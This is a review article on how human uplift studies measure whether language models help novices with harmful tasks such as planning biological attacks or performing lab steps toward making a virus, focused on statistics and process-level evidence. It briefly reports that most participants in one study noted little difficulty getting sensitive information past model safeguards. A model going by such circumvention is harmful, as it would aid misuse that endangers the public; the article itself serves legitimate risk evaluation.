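# Process-level human studies of where AI helps in complex harmful tasks

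## What human uplift studies measure, and what a final score leaves out

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the system, and compare the results. Most of these studies test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI companies and governments use the results when deciding how, or whether, to release a model. One worry behind much of this work is that a model might help someone with little training carry out a complex and harmful task, such as making a biological weapon.

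Uplift studies usually report a single comparison between groups, either of how many people finished the task or of how highly experts rated what they submitted. Some studies also record how people worked, so researchers can tell at which step an attempt failed and whether the AI removed the obstacle. Anyone who wants to act on a result needs this information.

The term "uplift" is slightly misleading because some uplift studies find no improvement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers who run these experiments, call it a misnomer for this reason in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. Uplift also has to be measured against a stated alternative. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal for judging tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, counts only what a model adds to other public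 sources such as internet search, open literature and online forums. By that measure, a chatbot that correctly recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could have used the textbook just as easily.

### Two arms and a ratio

Researchers call the groups "arms". In the most common design, the internet arm may use only the internet, while the LLM arm may also use one or more language models. Participants are assigned to the arms at random. This spreads skill, motivation and background evenly between the arms, on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from access to the model. A study's endpoint is the outcome used to judge success, such as completing the whole task. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomized trials of this kind. Their sizes ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median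 of 110.

Suppose 100 people in each arm attempt a task, and 20 finish in the LLM arm and 10 in the internet arm. The difference is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the share who finish in the LLM arm divided by the share who finish in the internet arm, which is 20% ÷ 10% = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness, but here the "risk" is the chance of finishing the task.

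Chance could produce part of that gap, so researchers report a confidence interval with the ratio. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The standard method for a risk ratio uses the ratio's logarithm, whose standard error here is √(1/20 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100) ≈ 0.36. Dividing and multiplying 2 by e^(1.96 × 0.36) ≈ 2.03 gives an interval from about 0.99 to 4.05. This interval barely includes 1, which would mean no effect, and it also includes a fourfold increase. With 1,000 people in each arm and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 1.60 and 2.50. The large terms under the root, 1/20 and 1/10, depend on how many people finished, so when very few finish, the interval stays wide however many took part.

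*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating every finding with its population, task, comparison, effect size and interval. It treats a claim that can't be stated this way as a likely overreach, which makes the format a useful test for the studies below.

### Harmless tasks in place of harmful ones

Researchers cannot responsibly give novices dangerous pathogens, so they substitute tasks that call for similar work with harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Its first requirement for such a task is that it use nothing hazardous and that no probable mistake create a hazard. The task should also represent what a particular, explicitly described attacker would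 have to do. A larger laboratory trial in 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), likewise gave 153 novices tasks that model a longer workflow.

The participants are substitutes too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI companies' chemical and biological tests, notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists. They have to assume which traits of an attacker matter and look for volunteers who share them. A conclusion about real misuse therefore depends on both the task and the participants being similar enough to the real ones, which the experiment itself does not test.

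### The planning studies of 2023 and 2024

The first controlled studies stayed out of the laboratory. Participants wrote plans or answers, and experts marked them. (An earlier classroom exercise had shown that chatbots could bring up sensitive biological information for non-scientists, but it had no control arm, so nobody could say what the same people would have found by searching.)

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study at RAND, a US policy research organization, in which twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed LLMs from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored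 the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed the highest and lowest scores, and then scored the plans again. The researchers combined biological and operational feasibility into one "viability" score using a geometric mean (the square root of the product), so that a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other.

The internet teams averaged 3.52 and the LLM teams 3.30. The 0.22-point gap in the internet teams' favor had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans scored as satisfactory.

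OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people working alone: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and spent roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each. Each question involved a different agent and process so that participants would not learn a complete method. Graders did not know whether an answer came from someone with access to GPT-4. On ten-point scales, GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and mean completeness by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively.

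None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction drew criticism, and OpenAI itself noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone without it. The biologists gained more than the students, but they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing, while the students used the standard version, so the larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from a model.

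*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) briefly describes a study in which teams of two, with either some formal training or none, had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. The control teams used the internet. The others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Experts scored each plan at four stages, and Meta combined the stage scores into one. Meta found no significant uplift, overall or in any subgroup it examined, but did not report the number of teams or the size of the difference.

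*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early evidence, found no significant uplift in any study that used internet access as the baseline. That is accurate, but it is weak evidence that AI gave no benefit. OpenAI acknowledged that its 100 participants allowed it to detect only very large effects, and RAND's main comparison had twelve teams, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected in either study. The studies also tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the null results are out of date.

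### What the scores could not show

All three studies tested what participants could write and did not test whether they could carry it out. Mouton and colleagues say their scores leave out the laboratory work, which they expected to be harder than the planning, and OpenAI says that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. The scores were also uninformative about the writing itself.

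In RAND's third scenario, the internet team scored 4.25 for biology and 3.00 for operations, which combine to 3.57. One of the LLM teams scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which combine to 2.37. The lower combined score doesn't show that the LLM team did much worse on biology but clearly better on operations. Mouton and colleagues traced the low total to biological details that were missing, confused or wrong.

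In a commentary for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) raised a related objection to OpenAI's marking. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, even correct ones. The rule reflected the fact that a failed early step would stop the work, but it meant that someone who needed only one correction could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. Walsh also noted that RAND's unsuccessful plans may have failed for different reasons, and that comparing those reasons could point to ways of reducing the risk.

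Even a higher score can be hard to interpret. OpenAI noticed that answers from the GPT-4 arm tended to be longer, and suggested that people who search the web do not always write down every detail they find. Part of the gain in completeness may therefore come from participants recording more of what they found, rather than finding more.

RAND's chat logs and team interviews change how its result should be interpreted. One model refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet and ended up with similar scores. The other model was more forthcoming, but its users lost time checking its answers. Both differences from the internet teams were small and statistically insignificant, but the first partly reflects that model's refusals and the second its reliability, so neither shows that a language model has nothing to offer.

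The best plan of all came from an extra team with long experience of LLMs, which scored 5.24. From the score alone a reader would conclude that skill with chatbots made the difference. The logs and interviews pointed to diligent reading of published research instead. (The team's plan also skipped the final round of scoring, which had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average.)

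Some uplift studies still report single scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, charts its uplift study as total and mean scores by participant.

### One low completion rate, several causes

The endpoint in a laboratory study is often less detailed than a mark out of nine, recording only whether the participant finished. It doesn't show why a novice failed. The model may have given bad advice. In preparatory work for the Los Alamos pilot, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Or the advice may have been sound, but the novice misunderstood it, or understood it but lacked the manual skill to follow it. A necessary material may also have been missing, or time may have run out.

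The sensible response to a low completion rate depends on its cause. If the model gave bad advice, the rate applies to that model and may not hold for its successor. If people misunderstood good advice, training them to use the model could change the result without changing the model. If they lacked manual skill, they needed practice, which text can only partly replace. If they couldn't get materials, controlling the supply matters more than anything a chatbot writes. If they ran out of time, the low rate is partly a product of the study's schedule, which an attacker need not follow. OpenAI raised this last possibility about its own five-hour sessions, but a simple record of how people worked largely ruled it out, because only 2 of the 100 participants had failed to finish in time.

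Manual skill is the most familiar case of tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how firmly to press the plunger of a pipette. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. Specialists dispute how much protection this barrier gives, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users. Written tests can do little to settle the dispute. OpenAI's completeness scale was meant to capture "tacit information", but a written answer contains only the tacit knowledge that someone was able to put into words.

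A final score can also hide an effect when few people finish the task. Imagine a task with two steps and 100 people in each arm. In the internet arm 40 people pass the first step, and in the LLM arm 64 do. Only one in 40 of those who reach the second step passes it, with or without the model. The expected number of finishers is then 1 in the internet arm and 1.6 in the LLM arm, so the true risk ratio is 1.6 at both the first step and the endpoint. But if two people finish in the LLM arm and one in the internet arm, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 22. An 80% chance of detecting the effect at the endpoint would require more than 5,000 people in each arm. At the first step, the original 200 people give an interval of 1.21 to 2.12, which excludes 1. A study of this size that reported only the endpoint would find no significant uplift, despite the large effect at the first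 step.

The steps reached in this example are a simple kind of process-level evidence, meaning records of how a person worked rather than the final result. Other kinds include chat logs, laboratory notebooks, interim answers and thoughts spoken aloud. Researchers can use these records to look for each person's failure point, the step or decision where the attempt went wrong or stopped. They can also look for the bottleneck, a step that limits overall success, so more people would finish if it were made easier.

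The step where the most people fail may not be the main bottleneck, so counting where people stopped is not enough to identify it. In the internet arm above, 60 people fail at the first step and 39 at the second. If people helped past a step then did as well as those who passed it unaided, getting everyone past the first step would raise the expected number of finishers only from 1 to 2.5, while getting everyone past the second would raise it to 40.

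Explanations drawn from process records lack the protection that random assignment gives the comparison between arms. Random assignment determines who gets the model, but not who misreads an instruction or reaches the second step. Mouton and colleagues had logs and interviews for the model whose users scored lower, and several plausible reasons for the lower scores, but concluded that they could not tell from the data which reason was right.

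## Watching people work and recording their reasoning

Researchers can record work in progress by watching it, asking participants to say what they are thinking, and collecting interim answers, confidence ratings, notes and survey replies. Each method misses something, and some change how participants work.

### Direct observation in the Los Alamos pilot

For their pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to each arm. The LLM arm had ChatGPT o1, a model that generates reasoning before its answer. Everyone received the same task description, materials and equipment for a routine exercise in which harmless laboratory bacteria make a protein. The exercise took three days, each building on the one before, and participants had two attempts. They worked separately while staff watched.

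| | Internet arm | LLM arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished, and a test found the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Only people who passed one day went on to the next, so the daily denominators shrink and the overall pass rate is the product of the daily rates. That product is 4/5 × 1/4 × 1/1 = 1/5 for the internet arm and 5/5 × 3/5 × 3/3 = 3/5 for the LLM arm. The LLM arm's pass rate was 1.25 times the internet arm's on day 1, 2.4 times on day 2 and equal on day 3, which makes its overall rate three times as high.

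The individual results make day 2 look more important and the model less so. Over both attempts the participants failed nine times, eight of them on day 2, and nobody who reached day 3 failed it. But the internet participant who failed on day 1 came back and passed all three days. Counting each person's first try at day 2, whenever it came, 2 of 5 passed with the internet and 3 of 5 with the model, a difference of one person. (In their text the researchers count only one extra internet finisher on the second attempt. Their table lists two, which the total of three requires.)

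The daily pass marks also didn't establish whether people had made the protein. They depended mainly on whether the bacteria had grown overnight, and bacteria can grow without making it. When the researchers tested samples from the seven people who had finished, they found the protein in only five. The other two, one in each arm, had passed every day, so the step at which their attempts went wrong is unknown.

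When people said they were stuck, a specialist offered help, such as suggestions for wording another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the researchers see more of the task, but the pass rates therefore describe novices with an expert at hand. The results table doesn't show who received help or when, so a reader can't tell whether the help narrowed or widened the gap between the arms.

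Some of the most useful observations came from the preparatory phase. Volunteers found the video-and-voice version of ChatGPT distracting. Some said it interrupted too often with questions, disliked its voice, or had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and most ended up relying on its text. The problem of invented red buttons seemed to disappear with o1, but its users complained that sifting through its overly detailed answers slowed them down. The pilot reported no timings that could be used to check that complaint.

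An observer can notice things that a participant doesn't, such as a clumsy movement or a skipped instruction, so observers have the best view of manual skill. But they can't see why someone stopped. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise recording what people do with the AI system and not guessing at their thoughts or feelings. They also want clear rules for when an observer may step in, and several observers taking notes independently, which matters because observers may disagree. Being watched can change how people work. The pilot can't be used to measure that effect because staff watched all ten participants for safety reasons.

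Because fewer participants reached the later stages, the researchers argued for segmented tasks, in which a participant can attempt each part even after failing the one before. Only four of the ten reached day 3 on their first attempt, so the pilot provides little evidence of how hard day 3 is for a novice. In a segmented task, all ten would have tried it, and each failure could be traced to a particular part. Segmentation would matter even more in the researchers' ideal task, which almost nobody could finish without AI.

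But they doubt that such a task is easy to find, and suggest adding obstacles to an ordinary one, such as a short time limit or incomplete materials. The segments would still show where people failed, but the point of failure would depend partly on where the researchers had put the obstacle. That makes it harder to draw conclusions about an attacker who would not face the same obstacle.

### Thinking aloud

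Asking people to think aloud as they work can help show whether someone sitting still at a screen is reading, confused or bored. Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) set out the theory behind this method. On their account, a small short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, and someone who thinks aloud voices part of its contents. Saying a thought that is already in words takes almost no effort. Putting an image into words takes time but should not change the thought.

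Asking people to explain their actions can change what they do next, because they have to look for information they would not otherwise have considered. Ericsson and Simon therefore predicted that thinking aloud might slow people down slightly without changing the course of their work, but that explaining could change it.

The theory also predicts that thinking aloud will miss practised actions, because people can't report what doesn't pass through short-term memory. People also seldom attend closely to their own movements, and they may fall silent when the task needs their full attention. This is a serious limitation for studying laboratory work, because thinking aloud is least informative about the steps that depend on tacit knowledge.

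Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the prediction. They had 24 students work on four kinds of problem, sometimes in silence and sometimes while talking. Talking raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose between gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It did not significantly change accuracy on anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. Average solving times rose on all four, by 7% to 44%.

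By Ericsson and Simon's criteria, thinking aloud should have been safe for the gambles and doubtful for the pattern puzzles, but the results were the reverse. Russo and colleagues suggested that talking competes with mental arithmetic for attention, and that people may try harder when they know others will hear their mistakes. They still thought that no other method gave as much insight into how people think. But because they could not predict from theory which tasks were safe, they recommended checking each task by comparing the results with those of a group that worked silently.

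The largest recent check, *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. In it, 640 people talked their way through arithmetic puzzles and 60 worked without being asked to talk. The talkers solved 49% of the puzzles and the others 53%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The talkers also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. The same puzzles were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking had not changed how people approached them. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behavior.

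Thinking aloud therefore seems likely to slow people down, and it may modestly change their accuracy on some tasks. In an uplift study with a strict time limit, the slowdown alone could cause someone to fail who would otherwise have finished. The recordings can also contain less useful information than researchers hope. Wurgaft and colleagues used software that reminded participants to speak whenever they had been too quiet over a 20-second stretch, but still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the puzzle.

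Researchers have since used the method to study how novices work with an LLM. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight students who knew some machine learning but were not experts an hour to repair a machine-learning program with ChatGPT's help. The researchers had planted three faults in the program. They recorded the students' screens and speech, saved the chats, and classified each exchange by whether the student led ChatGPT with planned, specific questions or was led by it.

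A student might ask a broad question about what is wrong with a program to save effort or because they are lost. Speech helped the researchers tell which, since students who were lost sometimes said so out loud. Four of the five highest scorers had led in at least half of their exchanges, but this doesn't show that leading produced the better results. Scores on a knowledge quiz before the task correlated very strongly with final performance (r = 0.93), so the students who led may have known more to begin with. All eight students thought aloud, so the study can't show whether talking affected their work.

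When participants work with an AI system, thinking aloud might also affect the result by changing what they type into the chat. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied people who solved a board-game puzzle with an assistant and then similar puzzles alone. Those who wrote out their reasoning in the chat tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). The assistant also gave different kinds of help depending on how people wrote to it. Participants chose how to chat, so these correlations don't establish cause. But if an instruction to think aloud led participants to type more of their reasoning, they would receive different help than the ordinary users they are meant to represent.

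### Interim answers and confidence ratings

Researchers can interrupt participants less by asking for answers only periodically. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with 57 biology novices working on computers. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. They also kept notes and wrote a reflection after each task, and the researchers logged most of their questions to the models. The researchers wanted to learn at what stage models help most, when they stop helping, and when they do harm.

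The study had eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to coding and long design exercises, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. Ten participants, whom the researchers classed as having non-scientific backgrounds, did the question sets. They alternated between internet-only and LLM conditions, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one coding or design task in a randomly assigned arm. Participants in the LLM arm could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

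Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is not quite the same as being "4.16× more accurate", the wording used in the paper. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold, which is still a large effect.

The LLM arm scored higher on seven of the eight sets. It also beat biology experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had at least 90.

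The interim answers give some idea of when the LLM helped. On three sets of questions with several correct choices, the LLM arm was closer to the right answer than the internet arm at every checkpoint, so some of the help must have come in the first half hour, before anyone submitted an answer. After that, the LLM arm's scores kept improving on most sets, while the internet arm's hardly changed.

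This makes it difficult to say when the help levelled off, since a 90-minute question allows at most three readings. Participants could also stop once they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. Unless the researchers carried their final answers forward, the later averages cover only the people still working, who may have been slower or more persistent than the rest.

The best evidence that the models misled people comes from the longest exercise, a design task in six parts. The internet arm averaged 0.582 and the LLM arm 0.534, and the LLM arm's performance declined slightly over time. The arms tied on the first part, the LLM arm did better on the fourth, and the internet arm did better on the second, third and fifth. Zhang and colleagues point out that everyone had received the key scientific paper, which left the models less to add. That could explain a tie, but not why people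 with more tools did worse on three parts. The overall difference was not statistically significant, so chance might explain the LLM arm's lower scores.

Participants in both arms were badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those in the LLM arm were right about 45% of the time and those in the internet arm about 35%. The LLM arm's ratings were therefore somewhat more trustworthy at the same stated confidence. But people in the LLM arm gave ratings above 90 far more often, so they may have produced more confident wrong answers in total. The number of confident errors could matter more than average calibration for someone planning laboratory work, because a person who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it.

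Asking for interim answers can affect the work too. Ericsson and Simon warned that a question may hint at what the researcher considers important, and that people may change how they work to have something to report. A request every half hour could make people commit to an answer early or reconsider one they would have kept. Both arms of Zhang and colleagues' study received the same requests, so the comparison between them is fair, but no group worked without interruption.

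An interim answer is particularly informative if participants give it before they get any help. Li and colleagues had participants make their first move in the puzzle and rate their confidence in it before the assistant became available. This gave the researchers a rough measure of what each person could do alone, which they could account for when analyzing later performance.

### Notes and surveys

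Notes can preserve a participant's sources, calculations and abandoned ideas with little disruption to the work. They are hard to interpret when the participant has a language model, because the model may have written them. Zhang and colleagues found that written responses in the LLM arm were about 38 words longer and more often set out as step-by-step lists, and concluded that many contained text from a model. A clear chain of reasoning in such a response is therefore weak evidence that the participant reasoned that way.

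What people leave out of their notes is also easy to misread. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The underlying finding is that 89.6% wrote nothing that indicated difficulty. The suggested questions for their reflections asked about unhelpful or frustrating answers but did not mention safeguards, so some people may have met a refusal and not thought it worth describing. (The percentages are a little odd as well. The paper gives them as shares of participants, but they match fractions of 77, and the whole study had 57 people. The unit may be one person's work on one set of tasks.)

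Language models did much of the categorizing of these texts, without information about which arm a response came from, and some results depend heavily on the method of counting. After statistical adjustment, signs of feeling overwhelmed were 39.5 percentage points more common in the LLM arm's responses. In the raw counts by participant, they appeared for 10.4% of the LLM arm and 20.6% of the internet arm. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the raw counts to compare the arms because they don't adjust for who answered which questions. Even so, this result needs confirmation before anyone builds on it, because its direction changes with the counting method.

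Surveys are the easiest record to collect, and they usually come after the work, so they do little to disturb it. Their weakness is that they rely on memory. Russo and colleagues also had students describe their thoughts immediately after solving a problem, with only their answer in front of them. These accounts contained 25% to 74% fewer statements than those of students who had talked while working. Students who were shown the original problem again made more statements, but the researchers suspected that some were reconstructions of what the students must have thought.

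The wording of a question also matters. Ericsson and Simon point out that a person asked directly whether they worked toward a particular subgoal can say yes without remembering anything. It is better evidence if the person names the subgoal when asked whether they had one, and better still if they mention it unprompted while working.

People are also poor judges of their own performance, so a survey alone would have missed the problems found in two studies. Prather and Reeves (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, watched novice programmers use AI tools in 21 laboratory sessions, with interviews and eye tracking. The students who struggled often thought they had done better than they had. In Bo and colleagues' study, students' ratings of their own machine-learning experience did not predict how well they did, but their quiz scores did.

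Zhang and colleagues' participants may have similarly misjudged the models' contribution. Asked what had been most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose the detection of errors. But in the researchers' adjusted estimates, correction of a major error was 37 percentage points more common in the LLM arm's responses, while people's own explaining and researching had not changed significantly. The researchers suggest that error correction may account for more of the improvement than participants realized. This needs further study, because the interval around the 37-point estimate runs from about 6 to 67 points, and a difference in how often corrections appear doesn't show that they raised the scores.

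### People get less from a model than it can give

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models without a human user, and on most question sets the best model beat the novices who had access to models. On two sets about laboratory biology, models alone scored 0.492 and 0.605, while assisted novices scored 0.253 and 0.422. Part of the gap may arise because the novices had several models to choose from and no way of knowing which was best. But they still left a lot of help unused, since copying the better model's answers would have raised their scores considerably.

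In one of the exceptions, a set of very difficult general questions, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211. The researchers took this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But they stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the result is weak evidence that people were adding something of their own.

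The shortfall could have arisen because participants rejected good answers, or because they never got the answers that the models were able to give. A rough calculation suggests that rejection explains only part of it. If novices had started with a model's answers, which were right 49% of the time, and replaced some with their own work, which was right perhaps 5% of the time (the internet arm's overall accuracy), they would have had to replace more than half to end up at 25%. That seems like a lot for people who often asked the models for direct answers. Some of the loss probably came earlier, from what they asked and how they asked it. Researchers call getting a model to show what it can do "model elicitation", and novices may be bad at it.

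There is also evidence that participants rejected the models' answers. The researchers found that participants tried to verify the models' output in 83.1% of cases and were unsure about conflicting answers from different models in 51.9%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who checks a correct answer against a paper they can't follow may well abandon it, even though checking is normally good practice.

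Bo and colleagues saw how this can happen within a single exchange. When students asked a broad question, ChatGPT would list possible fixes, sometimes more than ten. Students short of time could not pick out the ones that mattered, so correct advice went unused. The o1 users at Los Alamos made a similar complaint about long answers. Neither study measured how much help people lost this way, but answer length is worth recording because similar problems came up in two very different tasks.

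Deferring more to a model does not always help. Bo and colleagues' students accepted bad advice more often when they followed ChatGPT without a plan of their own. Experts can also defer to a model. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists labeled interview transcripts by topic while thinking aloud, and two assistants wrote down what they said. With a model's suggestions, the specialists worked more than twice as fast, at 225 words a minute compared with 96. They also used 71% of the labels the model proposed when they could see them, compared with 44% when they could not. Whether that shift was a mistake depends on whether the model was right. Deferring helped Zhang and colleagues' novices because the model they used was usually more reliable than they were.

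### Description or statistical power

After the pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure. They also think nobody needs a single yes-or-no answer, because regulators and developers are still trying to understand how AI changes what people do. They would prefer a detailed description, including several well-defined measures of success along the way, counts of each kind of mistake, and observers' accounts that carry as much weight as the numbers.

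Their results show why a significance test was of little use to them. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least as large as 1 of 5 people finishing against 3 of 5 would still occur by chance about 52% of the time. The ratio of the two completion rates is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.45 to 20. With five people in each arm, only a gap of four or more finishers could have reached the usual 5% threshold. The observations were more useful, because seeing the model invent a red button once was enough to show that this can happen, and comparing completion rates would not have revealed it.

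Description can't establish how often such a thing happens or whether it matters. The researchers say their results are consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift. Many questions about mechanisms also require comparisons. People said long answers slowed them down, but the same answers may have saved them a day of failed work. To find out which effect was larger, researchers would have to compare people who received long answers with similar people who did not. Differences in aptitude and motivation make that harder, which is a reason to use random assignment and larger samples.

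The researchers' rule for choosing a sample size shows the difficulty. They suggest making the LLM arm about as large as 1 divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which they connect with detecting a success that happens about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up need not equal the chance of succeeding. Even if each person had a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 would have no successes about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). And one success in the LLM arm would not show that the person needed the model.

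Zhang and colleagues tested for differences, reported intervals and corrected for the number of comparisons they made, while also collecting interim answers, notes and chats. They could do both partly because their tasks were easy to repeat. The ten people in the non-scientific group worked through about 200 questions between them. A three-day laboratory exercise gives only one result per person and needs staff to watch it. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices shows that larger samples are possible there too, but few groups could afford a trial of that size.

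A small descriptive study is a reasonable way to discover which obstacles exist, and Los Alamos found several with ten people. Showing that a model removes one of them requires a comparison large enough to rule out chance. The two approaches overlap more than Romero-Severson and colleagues allow, because researchers can compare the mistakes they want to count in each segment between arms. If a study counts enough kinds of mistake, some will differ between the arms by luck, so the researchers would need to decide in advance which differences to look for.

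## Dividing a task into steps and measuring how far people get

At Los Alamos, the daily pass marks divided the exercise into steps, but ten participants were too few to compare the arms at any step. In mid-2025 the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial and recorded how far each of its 153 novices got. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. About as many people finished in one arm as in the other, but the LLM arm was ahead at nearly every intermediate step. The strength of the second finding depends on how the researchers defined a step and which participants they compared.

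### The design of the trial

Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the LLM arm and 76 to the internet arm. The LLM arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. The internet arm could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or use AI.

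The five tasks were accurate pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA measurement. The researchers treated the middle three as the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and kept the tasks unconnected so that no one's work would combine into something dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Unlike at Los Alamos, no specialist helped people who were stuck, so the results are closer to what novices can do alone.

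Two coordinators, who had no part in the design or analysis, collected the samples. Staff measured samples from both arms in mixed batches, so they did not know which arm a sample came from. Participants did know their own arm, which could have affected anything they reported about themselves.

### Very few people finished

Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the trial's endpoint. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with LLM access cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. A one-sided test for whether the LLM arm did better gave a p-value of 0.759.

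Active Site explains in its summary that the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of completing each task, so one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. If two more people in the LLM arm had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.8.

The researchers chose their sample size assuming that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would finish, far more than actually did. The specialists and forecasters they surveyed also expected higher rates and a larger effect. At the internet arm's actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

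The results for each task show where the plan went wrong. The table gives the share of participants in each arm who succeeded, and the share who reached a "milestone", an intermediate target the researchers had registered in advance.

| | Succeeded, internet arm | Succeeded, LLM arm | Milestone, internet arm | Milestone, LLM arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 64% | 75% |
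| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |

The researchers had assumed that 53% of the internet arm would succeed at cell culture, which was nearly right. They had assumed 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, both more than three times the actual figure. Because two of the three tasks proved so hard, few participants were bound to reach an endpoint that required all three.

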